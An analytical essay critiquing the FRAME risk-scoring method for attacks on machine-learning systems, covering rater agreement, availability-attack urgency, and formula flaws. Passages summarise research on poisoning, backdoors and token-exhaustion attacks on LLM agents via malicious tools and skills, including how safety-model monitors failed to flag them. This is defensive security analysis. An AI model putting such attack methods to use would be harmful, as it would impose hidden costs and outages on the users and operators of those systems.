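Raters can do much better than this. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents make purchases for people. One rater scored the threats with AIVSS. Eight others, half from universities and half from industry, then scored 15 threats each out of a selection of 25. They worked independently, after practising on two examples. They filled in eleven CVSS ratings and ten factors about the agent, but never calculated a score or chose a severity band, so they couldn't steer towards a result that felt right. (One of Wunder and colleagues' participants admitted to doing exactly that, by picking an attack vector that would force a low score.)

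When the researchers worked out the bands, pairs of raters agreed 92.3% of the time. The raters matched the first rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.984 on Gwet's AC2 and 0.802 on Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval 0.520 to 0.978), which is more sensitive to how the threats are spread across the bands.

The practice examples and the questionnaire, which specified the payment system's setup for each threat, probably helped people agree. The researchers also compared broad bands, so two people could disagree on several of the 21 ratings and still end up in the same band. The high agreement shows that other people can reproduce the bands, but the bands could still misjudge the harm.

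Raters can seem to agree more or less closely depending on how agreement is measured. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical ratings 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. The second measure counts a one-level difference as agreement, but on a four-level scale, one level can separate a weak control from a fairly good one.

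They disagreed most often when a project's documents described a safeguard but nothing proved that anyone enforced it. FRAME's question about how well the company checks its training data has the same problem. One developer might answer from the written policy, and another from what happens when the company retrains the model.

### What counts as the right answer

To measure accuracy, researchers need a reference to compare ratings with, which in CVSS studies is usually an official answer. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared ratings by 73 students and professionals, who each had 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws, with those of the committee that maintains CVSS. According to Wunder and colleagues' summary, computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but the scores from those two groups also varied widely.

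NIST (2022) tested whether the CVSS formula matches the opinions its maintainers had recorded, and found that scores were off by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula therefore closely matches those experts' opinions, but this doesn't show that they were right about the harm.

Carrying out an attack gives stronger evidence than agreement does. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts to rate two flaws they had exploited. Their ratings of the first, Dirty Pipe, exactly matched those of three organisations. The second was in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. The NVD, Red Hat and Canonical agreed that an attacker needs no special privileges, but the analysts rated the privileges needed as High because the attack had required administrator access inside the container. If the other ratings stay as the NVD and Canonical set them, this change lowers the score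 from 8.6 to 7.7.

Raters' confidence can't replace this kind of evidence. In *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), 389 people rated flaws, some using a program that highlighted keywords in the descriptions. The program could make its users more confident but didn't consistently make them more accurate. The scenarios in FRAME's output could have a similar effect. A vivid story about a dishonest buyer might persuade an owner that the attack belongs at the top of the ranking, even if its score is wrong.

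### A blind test

A better test of FRAME would measure agreement, repeatability and accuracy separately. On the shopping site, it could work like this:

1. The organisers write down a description of the system and the threat actor, and keep a copy of the model as it is that day.
2. Someone who won't be rating anything picks twelve attacks from the top, middle and bottom of FRAME's list, including one that FRAME ruled out. They avoid near-duplicates and shuffle the order.
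3. Some of the developers fill in FRAME's questionnaire. Other people who know the system, including someone from sales and someone from the legal department, rate the likelihood and harm of each attack and then rank all twelve. Several outside experts do the same. Nobody sees FRAME's output or anyone else's answers.
4. Nine months later, the same people repeat the exercise from the original description, with some new attacks mixed in.
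5. A separate team tries every attack on the copy of the model, with a fixed allowance of time, accounts and queries. They record how far a worthless review rose, how many minutes of delay they caused, or how many training reviews they recovered.

The organisers could then make four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One person's ranking with another's | Agreement |
| A person's first ranking with their second | Repeatability |
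| FRAME's ranking with the results of the attacks | Accuracy |
| FRAME's accuracy with that of a simpler list | Whether the questionnaire and formulas help |

The simpler lists could include the CMLVSS order, the owner's ratings of harm without any formula, and a list that always puts evasion first. The organisers could also show the owners several unlabelled lists, including one that FRAME had produced for a different system. If the owners accepted that list as readily as the one for their own system, their agreement in the original evaluation would be very weak evidence that FRAME's rankings are right.

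Accuracy matters most near the top of the list, where the team spends its time. Suppose the team has time for only two fixes, and the trial attacks do 50 points of damage by rewording reviews, 40 by planting a backdoor, 20 by slowing the model and 10 by copying it. If FRAME puts rewording and the slowdown first, fixing those two prevents 70 points of damage. Fixing rewording and the backdoor would prevent 90, so a list that puts those two first is better for this site, even if every developer preferred FRAME's list.

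These invented points hide a difficult judgement about how many minutes of delay are as bad as one misleading review. No experiment can settle that, but the site's managers could agree on a number before anyone sees the results, so that they can't adjust it to favour a particular list.

*A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a narrower test of this kind on a model that sets generator output in a power grid. The researchers altered measurements such as electricity demand and recorded how far the generator settings moved. They used the results to make a reference ranking of the most vulnerable inputs and compared it with the ranking from their own method. The reference ranking stayed largely the same when they allowed larger or smaller changes to the measurements. Their comparison was easier because every attack had the same kind of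 effect, whereas attacks on the shopping site cause delays, leaks and bad rankings, which have to be weighed against one another.

The full test would take a lot of resources, but the owners could easily do one part of it, which is to each write down their top five attacks before opening FRAME's results.

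## Are availability attacks less urgent when the disruption is visible?

Some of the owners who agreed with FRAME thought availability attacks were less serious because the disruption is easy to notice. The review model's developers considered them less serious than manipulated rankings because, in Shapira and colleagues' summary, they are "likely to be noticed and addressed quickly by platform users or administrators". The owners of the email malware filter were content that no availability attack had reached their top five, because the disruption "often alerts system owners to potential issues", which lets them respond quickly.

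The argument has three premises:

1. People soon notice when a system becomes slow or stops working.
2. Once they notice, they fix it soon.
3. A wrong output, by contrast, can go unseen for months.

The total harm from an attack depends on how much harm it does in each hour as well as how long it lasts. The three premises are all about time, so they are not enough to support the owners' conclusion that availability attacks do less harm in total and can wait.

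### Counting the loss

A simple formula for the loss from one successful attack is:

Loss = harm per hour × (time to notice + time to repair) + lasting harm

Lasting harm is whatever remains after the repair, such as leaked data or customers who never come back.

Suppose a slowdown costs the shopping site $5,000 an hour in lost sales. Customers complain within half an hour, and the developers need two more hours to block the reviews that caused it. If there is no lasting harm, the total loss is $12,500. A manipulated review that misleads only a few buyers costs $100 an hour, but nobody notices it for 60 days, so the site loses $144,000 before repairs begin. The hidden attack costs a fiftieth as much per hour but more than eleven times as much in total, so on these invented figures the owners are right to treat the visible attack as less urgent.

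If a slowdown costs a satellite operator $200,000 an hour, and takes the same half hour to notice and two hours to repair, the loss is $500,000. This slowdown is as visible as the one on the shopping site, but it costs 40 times as much, and more than three times as much as the hidden attack. Even if the operator noticed it instantly, the loss would be $400,000, because visibility shortens only the time to notice, not the two-hour repair. With 2.5 hours to notice and repair, any slowdown that costs more than $57,600 an hour causes a larger loss than the hidden attack.

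The formula covers a single incident, but attackers can come back. If the site's developers clear the queue without closing the gap, the fake buyer can open a new account and repeat the attack. Twelve such slowdowns would cost $150,000, slightly more than the hidden attack. The premise that people fix what they notice therefore has to mean that they stop the attack from working, not just that they get the reviews moving again.

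### How quickly people notice

A slow system is probably easier to spot than one that makes bad decisions. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021), in *Odyssey*, a report for the research organisation MITRE, point out that security software already looks for programs that run abnormally. They consider it much harder to recognise that someone has altered a system's decisions. They also define loss of availability narrowly, as a model running unacceptably slowly or failing to function, and the owners' argument works best under this definition.

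Evidence from real services is more mixed. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined failures at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. The study covers failures of all kinds, not attacks in particular. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Engineers took 1.12 units of time on average to bring a generative AI incident under control and 0.65 units for other incidents. (Microsoft published only relative times, so nobody outside the company knows what a unit is.)

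Users do notice problems, as the review model's developers expected. But engineers dealt with incidents more slowly when a person reported them than when a monitor did. A team that relies on its customers to report incidents will probably have longer outages than one with a good monitor. Nearly half of the generative AI services in the study were still in development or preview, so their monitoring may have improved since.

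Two of the cases look a lot like resource attacks, and they support the owners' judgement. In one, a malicious user got around a limit on batch size, and the engineers blocked the user and enforced the limit. In the other, a single user's requests overloaded a service until the engineers slowed that user's requests. The engineers did not need a new model or a new defence for either repair.

Disruption is harder to notice when a service stays fast but its answers get worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to report poorer answers from its Claude models in early August 2025. The company had trouble telling these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The cause was three infrastructure bugs. Even with no attacker trying to stay hidden,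 a large company with many users took several weeks to recognise the problem.

How quickly an owner notices a disruption therefore depends partly on their monitoring. The review model's developers could measure this by deliberately delaying some test reviews and timing how long it takes someone to report the delay.

### Systems that can't wait

In FRAME's scenario, a communications satellite moves its beams from one area to another, and a model keeps deciding which areas to serve based on current demand. An attacker uses infected devices on the ground to send traffic that takes the model unusually long to process. The operators may see the delay at once, but by the time a late decision arrives, demand has changed and the decision is wrong.

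FRAME scored this attack more than twice as high as the slowdown on the shopping site. The satellite model's owners named availability and integrity as their most critical risks and stressed how severe the real-time consequences would be. They answered the same questionnaire as the review model's developers but came to nearly the opposite view of slowdowns.

Traffic steering in a mobile network has the same difficulty, since the model has to set priorities while people are using their phones. FRAME scored the slowdown in that system at only 3.438, but none of the published comments from the system's owners or the experts suggests that the slowdown matters less because it is easy to see.

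An availability attack can cause worse harm than a poor connection. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes attacks that make language models produce needlessly long answers. If a robot or self-driving vehicle depends on such a model, the delay could stop it from responding in time and put people nearby at risk. Nearly all the loss from a collision is lasting, and it occurs before anyone could have opened an incident report.

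An attack that everybody would notice may still be among the most urgent to prepare for if it does its damage within seconds, because the team has to build the defence beforehand. The owner can reasonably put off building a defence if the damage is easy to repair after it begins.

### Damage that builds up slowly

When the owners spoke of disruption, they probably meant slowdowns and outages, but availability attacks also include poisoning that makes a model's answers useless. Four of the nine availability attacks in the top-five lists for FRAME's six systems are of this kind.

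The traffic-steering list includes an availability attack whose disruption is gradual. The attacker's devices send traffic that looks legitimate, and the operator later uses records of it to retrain the model. The model's priorities then drift away from what the network needs. Customers get slower connections, and some parts of the network sit underused. Because the decline is gradual, it looks very much like the effect of having more customers.

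NIST (2025) partly agrees with the owners. Its taxonomy of attacks describes availability poisoning as "usually detectable" because the damage is large enough to show up in standard performance measures such as accuracy. But to calculate accuracy, a team needs correct answers to compare with the model's. The shopping site has no official list of good reviews, only readers' "helpful" votes, and the fake buyer can cast those too. If the team tests the model on the poisoned votes, the model may appear to be doing well. An attacker who does a little damage at each retraining could also keep the model's performance within its normal range.

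NIST adds that preventing these attacks during training may be better than detecting them in testing or deployment. By deployment, users are already getting bad answers, and the developers have to work out which records to remove before they can retrain.

One of NIST's examples of availability poisoning would cause no visible disruption at first. Some industrial plants use a model to detect attacks on their control systems, and retrain it on data from daily operation because the readings drift over time. An attacker can corrupt that data so the detector later misses a real attack. Until then, the plant runs normally and the detector raises no alarm, as an uncorrupted detector would in a plant that isn't under attack.

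### Costs that appear only on the bill

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. An agent that works through a task with external tools may use thousands of tokens that its user never reads. An attacker can therefore run up a large bill without changing the answer.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool to test an attack of this kind on six language models and two sets of tasks. In the worst case, the average output per task rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255, and the smallest increase was about 65-fold. Users would often still have got what they asked for. With Llama 3.3, the attack worked and the agent still completed the task 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.1% without an attack. The effect was easier to see with Qwen 3, where the figures were 80.5% and 94.6%.

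The researchers then tried several defences. One asked the model to reflect on its own behaviour, and two others used separate safety models to read the whole record of the task. Each of the three flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. This is not very surprising, since the safety models check for harmful content and the records contained only a lot of unnecessary work. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped the cost, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed, and the owner can't tell from a limit that an attack has taken place.

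Other people using the same machine would have been more likely to notice a problem than the person whose agent was under attack, who would see a correct answer. A harmless job running on that machine slowed to about half its normal speed on average, and in one case fell from 4,001 tokens a second to 1,417. The other users would see a slow service but not know why. Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool, so the effects in a live service may be different.

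Coding agents have a similar weakness. *SkillBloat* (2026) reports tests of malicious "skills", sets of instructions that users install to extend an agent. Across four combinations of agent and model, the most effective versions raised token use by an average of 5.42 to 10.15 times. The largest increase for a single task was 75.86 times. The cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

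An extra $5.20 on a single run of the task would go unnoticed. If a company runs the task 100 times a day and checks its bill once a month, it would lose $15,600 before anyone noticed, which is more than the shopping site lost in its public slowdown. An alert that compared each day's spending with the previous day's could cut the loss to about $520.

Spending limits are the obvious answer, but they can cause disruption themselves. In the *SkillBloat* tests, limits on output reduced the waste but sometimes stopped the agent from finishing its task. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) lists exhausted budgets and interrupted tasks among an attacker's possible goals. A company that sets a hard limit trades a hidden cost for a visible outage. That may well be a good trade, but perhaps not for an agent that handles urgent orders.

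Researchers have much better evidence on the size of these effects than on how soon an owner would notice them. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the measures used for many published attacks, such as delay, energy use and output length. *Clawdrain* (2026) criticises existing evaluations because they rarely separate the resources an attack consumes from whether the task succeeds and what a user could see on the screen. It also finds little evidence from deployed agents. To test the owners' first premise properly, researchers would have to run these attacks against a working service whose staff didn't know when to expect them.

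### Noticing a fault without recognising an attack

Slow reviews on the shopping site could result from an attack, a failing server, a bad software update or a busy Saturday. Chen and colleagues found that a single symptom could have many causes. For example, strange output from a model might come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, errors in the code or misuse. In one incident, a customer had driven up a service's processor use by setting up queries badly, which could easily have looked like an attack from the outside.

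Engineers facing an outage treat the symptom first. Errors in code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents in the study, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing the code. More often they restored an earlier version, changed a setting or improvised. Sometimes they added capacity or raised a limit, such as the time allowed for a request.

Those are sensible repairs for an accidental fault, but some of them would help an attacker. If the review model's developers respond to a slow queue by renting more servers, they pay to process the fake buyer's reviews. If they raise the time limit, each of those reviews can hold up the queue for longer. In either case, customers may stop complaining and the developers may record the problem as solved.

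### When the repair helps the attacker

The most awkward case for the owners is an attack that works because people notice it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured the dictionary attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). An attacker who controlled only about 1% of the training messages (101 attack messages, with a training set of 10,000) could make the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter.

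The user will notice the disruption fairly soon, and the quickest repair is to switch off the spam filter, as the spammer intends. This takes little time but exposes the user to everything the filter used to stop.

This matters for the owners of the email malware filter, who were relying on disruption to alert them. If the filter began to block invoices and contracts, staff would certainly complain. Managers might then tell the security team to loosen or bypass the filter until someone found the cause, which could let malware through. An availability attack on a security system can make other attacks possible, so the system's owner has to count the losses from those attacks too.

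Nelson and colleagues also tested a version that targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. A well-informed attacker could keep the message out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the message, the attack still changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the target messages. Both versions are availability attacks that poison the same filter with junk mail. The other version makes the filter useless within days, but the victim of the targeted version may never discover it because all other mail arrives as usual.

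### Privacy attacks can be noticeable too

Privacy attacks can be visible too. When the experts reviewed FRAME's results for the email filter, they gave the privacy attacks slightly lower relevance scores because the attacker has to send many queries, which somebody might notice.

The experts didn't apply this consistently. They gave evasion the highest marks of any attack on the same filter, even though it also takes many attempts. Their marks may be defensible, because once the attacker has found wording that works, a single email can do the damage unnoticed.

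The time to notice also matters for privacy attacks. An owner who spots the queries early can block the sender and lose very little, but can't take back other people's emails once the attacker has reconstructed them. In the formula, nearly all the loss is lasting harm, and the time to notice matters only if it is shorter than the time the attack takes.

### What FRAME asks about detection

None of FRAME's 33 questions covers how long an attack would take to notice or repair. Two come fairly close, one about how thoroughly the company checks inputs to the deployed model, which may include looking for anomalies, and one about whether the company evaluates its models in live use. FRAME treats the answers as obstacles to carrying out an attack, and it doesn't apply the question about live evaluation to slowdowns. It also includes a question about how easily the attacker could observe delays in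 the system, because the attacker can use them as feedback, but not one about how easily the owner could observe them.

The experts nevertheless approved of the lower scores for availability and privacy attacks on the review model. Shapira and colleagues attribute these scores to the attacks' "limited impact or detectability". FRAME does not measure how soon an owner would notice an attack, so detectability could have affected the scores only through the owners' answers about impact.

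The severity scores may already account for how quickly a visible disruption would be fixed. The questionnaire asks how severe the impact would be if certain reviews took unusually long to process, but it doesn't say how long the slowdown would last. A developer who imagines two hours might answer "Low", while a colleague who imagines a week might answer "High". Shapira and colleagues kept the owners' answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell what duration the review model's developers had in mind. If the developers assumed a quick repair, the slowdown's score of 2.849 already reflects that, and moving the attack further down the list would count it twice. If they didn't, the score leaves out something they consider important. The experts behind CMLVSS may have made a similar assumption when they gave denial of service such a low weight.

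The questionnaire would be more useful with separate questions about how much harm the attack would do in an hour, how many hours it would last, and what harm would remain afterwards.

### Rating detection separately

Engineers in other industries already give detection its own rating. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which car makers and many other manufacturers use, a team lists the ways in which a product or process could fail. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effects are), occurrence (how often the cause is likely to arise) and detection (how likely the existing checks are to miss it). The traditional method multiplies the three ratings:

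Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest numbers. A security team that did this would at least have to write down how visible it thinks each attack is, and colleagues could dispute the rating.

"Detection" usually has a stricter meaning in FMEA than the one the owners rely on. The rating measures how well tests and inspections catch a fault before the product reaches the customer, so a slowdown that shoppers report within half an hour would get a poor rating.

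Multiplying the ratings causes problems even if a team uses the looser meaning. The following table gives invented ratings for the three attacks from the loss calculation, with the same occurrence rating for each so that it doesn't affect their order.

| Attack | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the review model | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 | $12,500 |
| Hidden manipulation of reviews | 4 | 5 | 9 | 180 | $144,000 |
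| Slowing the satellite's model | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 | $500,000 |

The hidden manipulation has a much higher product than the satellite attack, even though the satellite attack costs more than three times as much. A low detection rating reduces the whole product, but noticing an attack sooner reduces only part of the loss. If the satellite operator improved its detection rating from 2 to 1, the product would halve. If it noticed the slowdown in 15 minutes instead of 30, the loss would fall by only 10%, from $500,000 to $450,000. The owners make the same mistake when they assume that noticing an attack quickly reduces the whole loss.

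Critics of FMEA also object that the ratings are ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Very different failures can also get the same product. A catastrophic failure with ratings of 10, 3 and 2 gets 60, and so does a minor one with ratings of 3, 4 and 5. The thousand possible combinations produce only 120 different results, with large gaps between some of them, such as the one between 900 and 1,000. A one-point disagreement about one rating changes the product by 100 if the other two ratings are both 10, but by only 4 if they are both 2.

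In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the ratings with a table. The team looks up its combination of ratings in the table to find a high, medium or low priority for action, with severity given the most weight. This is close to the decision rules of SSVC, except that the table also includes detection.

The handbook also has a supplementary method for faults that arise while someone is driving, in which the team rates monitoring instead of detection. Monitoring covers whether the car or its driver would notice the fault and respond in time to stay safe. This suits availability attacks better than rating only whether people would notice, because it compares the response time with the speed of the harm. A response time of two and a half hours might be acceptable for late reviews, but it would be far too long for a satellite that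 has to choose its next beam now.

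## Can the formulas bear the ranking?

FMEA's critics object to multiplying ratings that are really ranks, and the same objection applies to most severity scores for attacks on machine-learning systems. An owner who rates one harm "High" and another "Very High" has ranked the harms but hasn't said whether the second is slightly worse or ten times worse. FRAME's formula requires this information because it turns the labels into numbers and multiplies them.

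### Multiplying labels

Suppose one attack has medium likelihood and medium harm, while another has low likelihood but very high harm. The table shows the scores both attacks get under two ways of turning these labels into numbers.

| | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Medium × Medium | Low × Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
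| Uneven steps | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Both scales keep the labels in order, but each ranks a different attack first. Shapira and colleagues say that FRAME scales the owner's answers between zero and one, but they don't publish the number for each label.

If one attack rates at least as high as another on both likelihood and harm, the product of its two scores will be at least as high, whatever numbers the labels stand for. The choice of numbers can change the ranking when one attack is more likely and the other more harmful, which is also when a team most needs a formula.

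CVSS has the same problem. In version 3.1, an attack over a network gets 0.85, one from an adjacent network 0.62, one from the machine itself 0.55, and one that needs physical contact 0.2. The last gap is five times the one before it. The equations in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* also multiply the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 if the attack's effects spread beyond the vulnerable component. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) point out that the specification justifies neither the numbers nor the equation. They repeat a complaint that Spring and other colleagues had made a year earlier in *Time to Change the CVSS?*, that using CVSS amounts to claiming "faster + fastest = 6".

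Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) makes a related objection to tables that combine a likelihood label with a harm label. Suppose "Low" means anything below 0.5 and "High" anything above it. An attack with a likelihood of 0.45 and a harm of 0.45 is Low on both, and the product is about 0.20. An attack with a likelihood of 0.55 and a harm of 0.1 is High on likelihood and Low on harm, so the table ranks it higher, although its product is only 0.055. Cox showed that such tables can do worse than random choice when the most harmful risks tend to be the least likely. Attacks on models may well follow that pattern, since a backdoor is usually more harmful than a single reworded review but much harder to plant.

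### The case for a rough order

Mell and colleagues agree that this kind of arithmetic is usually invalid, but they accept it in CVSS as long as people use the scores only to rank flaws. On this view, someone has to test whether the equation ranks flaws the way experts want, but doesn't have to justify its constants.

The maintainers of CVSS designed it with such an order in mind. They sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced those levels as closely as possible. Mell and colleagues tested the result with 12 experts from the committee that maintains CVSS. Each expert compared pairs drawn from 66 combinations of ratings, which together covered 90% of the flaws scored in the National Vulnerability Database. For each pair, the expert said which combination was more severe and whether the difference was large. The researchers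 used a voting procedure to merge the answers into one ranking, then looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that fitted it. For 65 of the 66 combinations, the CVSS score fell in the same severity band as the fitted score.

The individual experts were less consistent. On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs, and on 14.4% each thought a different flaw was worse. One expert repeated the exercise and reversed 13.3% of the pairs. The merged order was steadier because individual mistakes partly cancelled out.

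This is a reasonable defence of CVSS, although nobody has run the same test on the other 2,430 combinations that score above zero. The defence doesn't yet apply to FRAME, because the experts who judged its scores had already seen them.

The defence also depends on people using the scores only for ranking, which they often don't. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute found that too many organisations take the base score as a measure of their own risk. FRAME's designers also go beyond ranking. They compare scores between systems and multiply them by a new success rate once a defence is in place, and both steps treat a score of 6 as twice a score of 3.

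### The misprint in the impact formula

FRAME's impact formula, as printed, is missing the "1 −" at the start, so impact falls as harm rises. An attack whose only harm is rated 0.9 gets an impact of 0.1 instead of 0.9, and one whose only harm is rated 1.0 gets zero and drops off the list.

The published scores almost certainly come from the correct version of the formula. FRAME gave evasion a score of 7.48 on the email malware filter, and a score can't be more than ten times the impact, so the impact was at least 0.748. Evasion has only one harm in the experts' table. To get that impact from the printed formula, the filter's owners would have had to rate that harm at 0.252 or less, but they stressed how severe the attack would be.

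Traffic steering gives even clearer evidence. A poisoning attack there scored 6.414 and has three harms. If the owners rated all three equally, each rating would have to be below 0.14 under the printed formula, even though the owners agreed that the attack was among the most serious.

The misprint therefore probably doesn't affect the published rankings, but it would affect a team that built its own ranking from the article. Shapira and colleagues posted the article in August 2025 and have not revised it. A team can catch the mistake by raising one harm rating and checking whether the attack's score goes up.

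### Scores that depend on the rest of the list

Because FRAME scales feasibility between the least and most feasible attacks on the list, an attack's score depends on what else is there. For example, attack A has a feasibility of 0.64, and its success rate times its impact is 0.4. Attack B has a feasibility of 0.24, but its success rate times its impact is 0.7. A is the most feasible attack on the list, so its score before the final multiplication by ten is always 0.4. B's score depends on the least feasible attack:

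| Lowest feasibility on the list | B's scaled feasibility | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

B leads in the first case and A in the second, although neither attack has changed. A team could reverse their order by removing an obscure attack from the bottom of the list or by making that attack slightly easier.

FRAME adds a tiny constant, ε, to every feasibility, but the article doesn't give its value. This is a problem if any attack on the list is impossible, because a feasibility of zero makes ε the bottom of the scale for all the others.

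The next table takes the three attacks from the earlier worked example and adds a fourth, which is impossible on this site:

| List | ε | Rewording | Slowdown | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attacks | Left out | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Impossible attack added | 0.001 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Impossible attack added | 0.000001 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

Adding an attack that nobody can carry out moves the backdoor from last place to second or first, depending on ε. A smaller ε lowers the bottom of the scale, so all the possible attacks score almost the same on feasibility and their order depends on the harm ratings. FRAME's formula uses the lowest value across all attacks, and a list of more than seventy will often include some with a feasibility of zero.

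The same formula is undefined for physical attacks on the review model. Nobody can carry one out, so every attack has the same physical feasibility, and the formula divides zero by zero. The program must have a rule for this, presumably to treat physical feasibility as zero, but the article doesn't include one.

Scaling can also erase an answer completely. As printed, FRAME multiplies every attack's digital feasibility by the owner's answer about how easily the threat actor can submit inputs. Suppose the shopping site makes it much harder to post reviews, and this answer falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The three feasibilities fall from 0.64, 0.24 and 0.04 to 0.128, 0.048 and 0.008. After scaling they are still 1, 0.65 and 0, so no score changes. (The answer would matter more if the program applied it only to the attacks that the experts' table marks for digital access, as the designers may have intended.)

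FRAME stretches its scale to fit each system's own list of attacks. This shouldn't change the order of attacks on one system, because it affects them all equally, but it matters when people compare systems. The satellite's slowdown scored more than twice as high as the review model's. It may well be more serious, but the gap between the scores doesn't measure by how much.

A team could avoid most of this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. For every system and every list, it might assign a score of 1 to a feasibility of 1, and a score of 0 to any feasibility of 0.001 or less. The choice of 0.001 would still be arbitrary, but adding or removing an attack would no longer change the other attacks' scores.

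### Counting the same harm more than once

The experts' table marks one harm each for evasion, slowdowns and model extraction. It marks two for data reconstruction, which also discloses general characteristics of the data, and three for poisoning that degrades the whole model: wrong outputs everywhere, slower responses on all inputs, and slower training. Even with the correct impact formula, an attack with more marked harms gets a higher impact for the same answers.

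| Rating given to every harm | One harm | Two harms | Three harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

An owner who answers every question with the middle value, 0.5, expresses no preference between the attacks, yet this kind of poisoning gets an impact of 0.875 and evasion gets 0.5. The relative gap is largest when the owner considers the harms minor. Three harms rated 0.2 together count almost two and a half times as much as one.

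The formula comes from probability, where it gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. But a rating of 0.5 doesn't mean a harm has a 50% chance of happening, and the three harms of poisoning aren't independent. They also may not all occur. For example, mislabelled reviews could make the model worse without making it slower.

The result also depends on how the designers divided the questions. For the review model, FRAME has one question about reviews with wrong scores, with two examples, a poor review at the top of the page and a helpful one hidden further down. If these were separate questions and the owner rated each at 0.5, evasion's impact would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 without any change to the site.

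Using only the highest rating would avoid this, as FIPS 199 does when it rates a system by its most sensitive information. For the image-ranking model, poisoning ranked third with a score of 4.694, and model extraction ranked fourth with 2.682. If the owners rated all three poisoning harms at 0.5, using the highest rating would cut the poisoning score to 2.68, almost equal to extraction's.

Using the highest rating also has a drawback, because an attack that does three kinds of serious damage ranks no higher than an attack that does one. A team could calculate the ranking both ways and look more closely at any attack whose rank changes a lot.

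### Rescoring after a defence

When FRAME rescores an attack after adversarial retraining, it counts the success rate twice. For an attack with only one route, digital or physical, the correction is to replace the old rate with the new one:

New score = old score × (new success rate / old success rate)

For evasion on the review model, the new rate was 0.3, but Shapira and colleagues don't give the old one. If the old rate was 0.6, the corrected score is 5.984 × 0.3 / 0.6, or 2.99, instead of FRAME's 1.795. Evasion then stays first, just ahead of the slowdown, which scores 2.849.

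However, 0.6 is close to the lowest possible value for the success rate before retraining. A score can't exceed ten times the success rate, so that earlier rate must have been at least 0.598. If it was above about 0.63, the slowdown ranks first after all. If it was above about 0.67, evasion falls to fourth, behind both slowdowns and model extraction. FRAME's figure of 1.795 is right only if the attack succeeded every time before retraining.

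So the correction may not change which attack comes first, but it does change the size of the lead. In the published list, the slowdown scores 59% more than evasion, but with an old rate of 0.7 it would score only 11% more. The developers might move straight on to slowdowns if the lead is 59%, but should probably keep working on both problems if it is 11%.

If an attack has two routes, its combined likelihood must be fully recalculated when a defence is added. In the earlier road-sign example, altered image files had a likelihood of 0.2 and stickers 0.5, for a combined likelihood of 0.6. If retraining halves the success rate of the altered files but doesn't affect the stickers, the combined likelihood is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. Multiplying the original combined likelihood by 0.5 would give 0.3, which would greatly overstate the protection.

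Shapira and colleagues also suggest rescoring after input sanitation, which means cleaning or rejecting suspicious inputs. The obvious way to rescore is to change the owner's answer about checks on inputs. But if evasion is still the most feasible attack after that change, its scaled feasibility remains 1 and its score doesn't change. The developers could build a good filter against reworded reviews and see no improvement in the score.

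### One step in one answer

FRAME prints scores to three decimal places, but a small difference in one answer may explain some large gaps between scores. Evasion with decision-only feedback scored 7.48 on both the email filter and the image-ranking model. It scored 5.984, exactly 0.8 times as much, on both the review model and the product-search model. That ratio would result if the first two owners rated the harm "Very High" (1.0) and the other two rated it "High" (0.8).

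The satellite and traffic-steering scores fit the same pattern. Evasion scored 7.389 for satellite and 5.542 for traffic steering, a ratio of 0.75, which matches a drop in harm from "High" (0.8) to "Medium" (0.6). A change in one feasibility answer is less likely to produce such neat ratios, because FRAME takes logarithms of feasibility but multiplies by harm directly. The owners' answers are confidential, so other combinations of answers remain possible.

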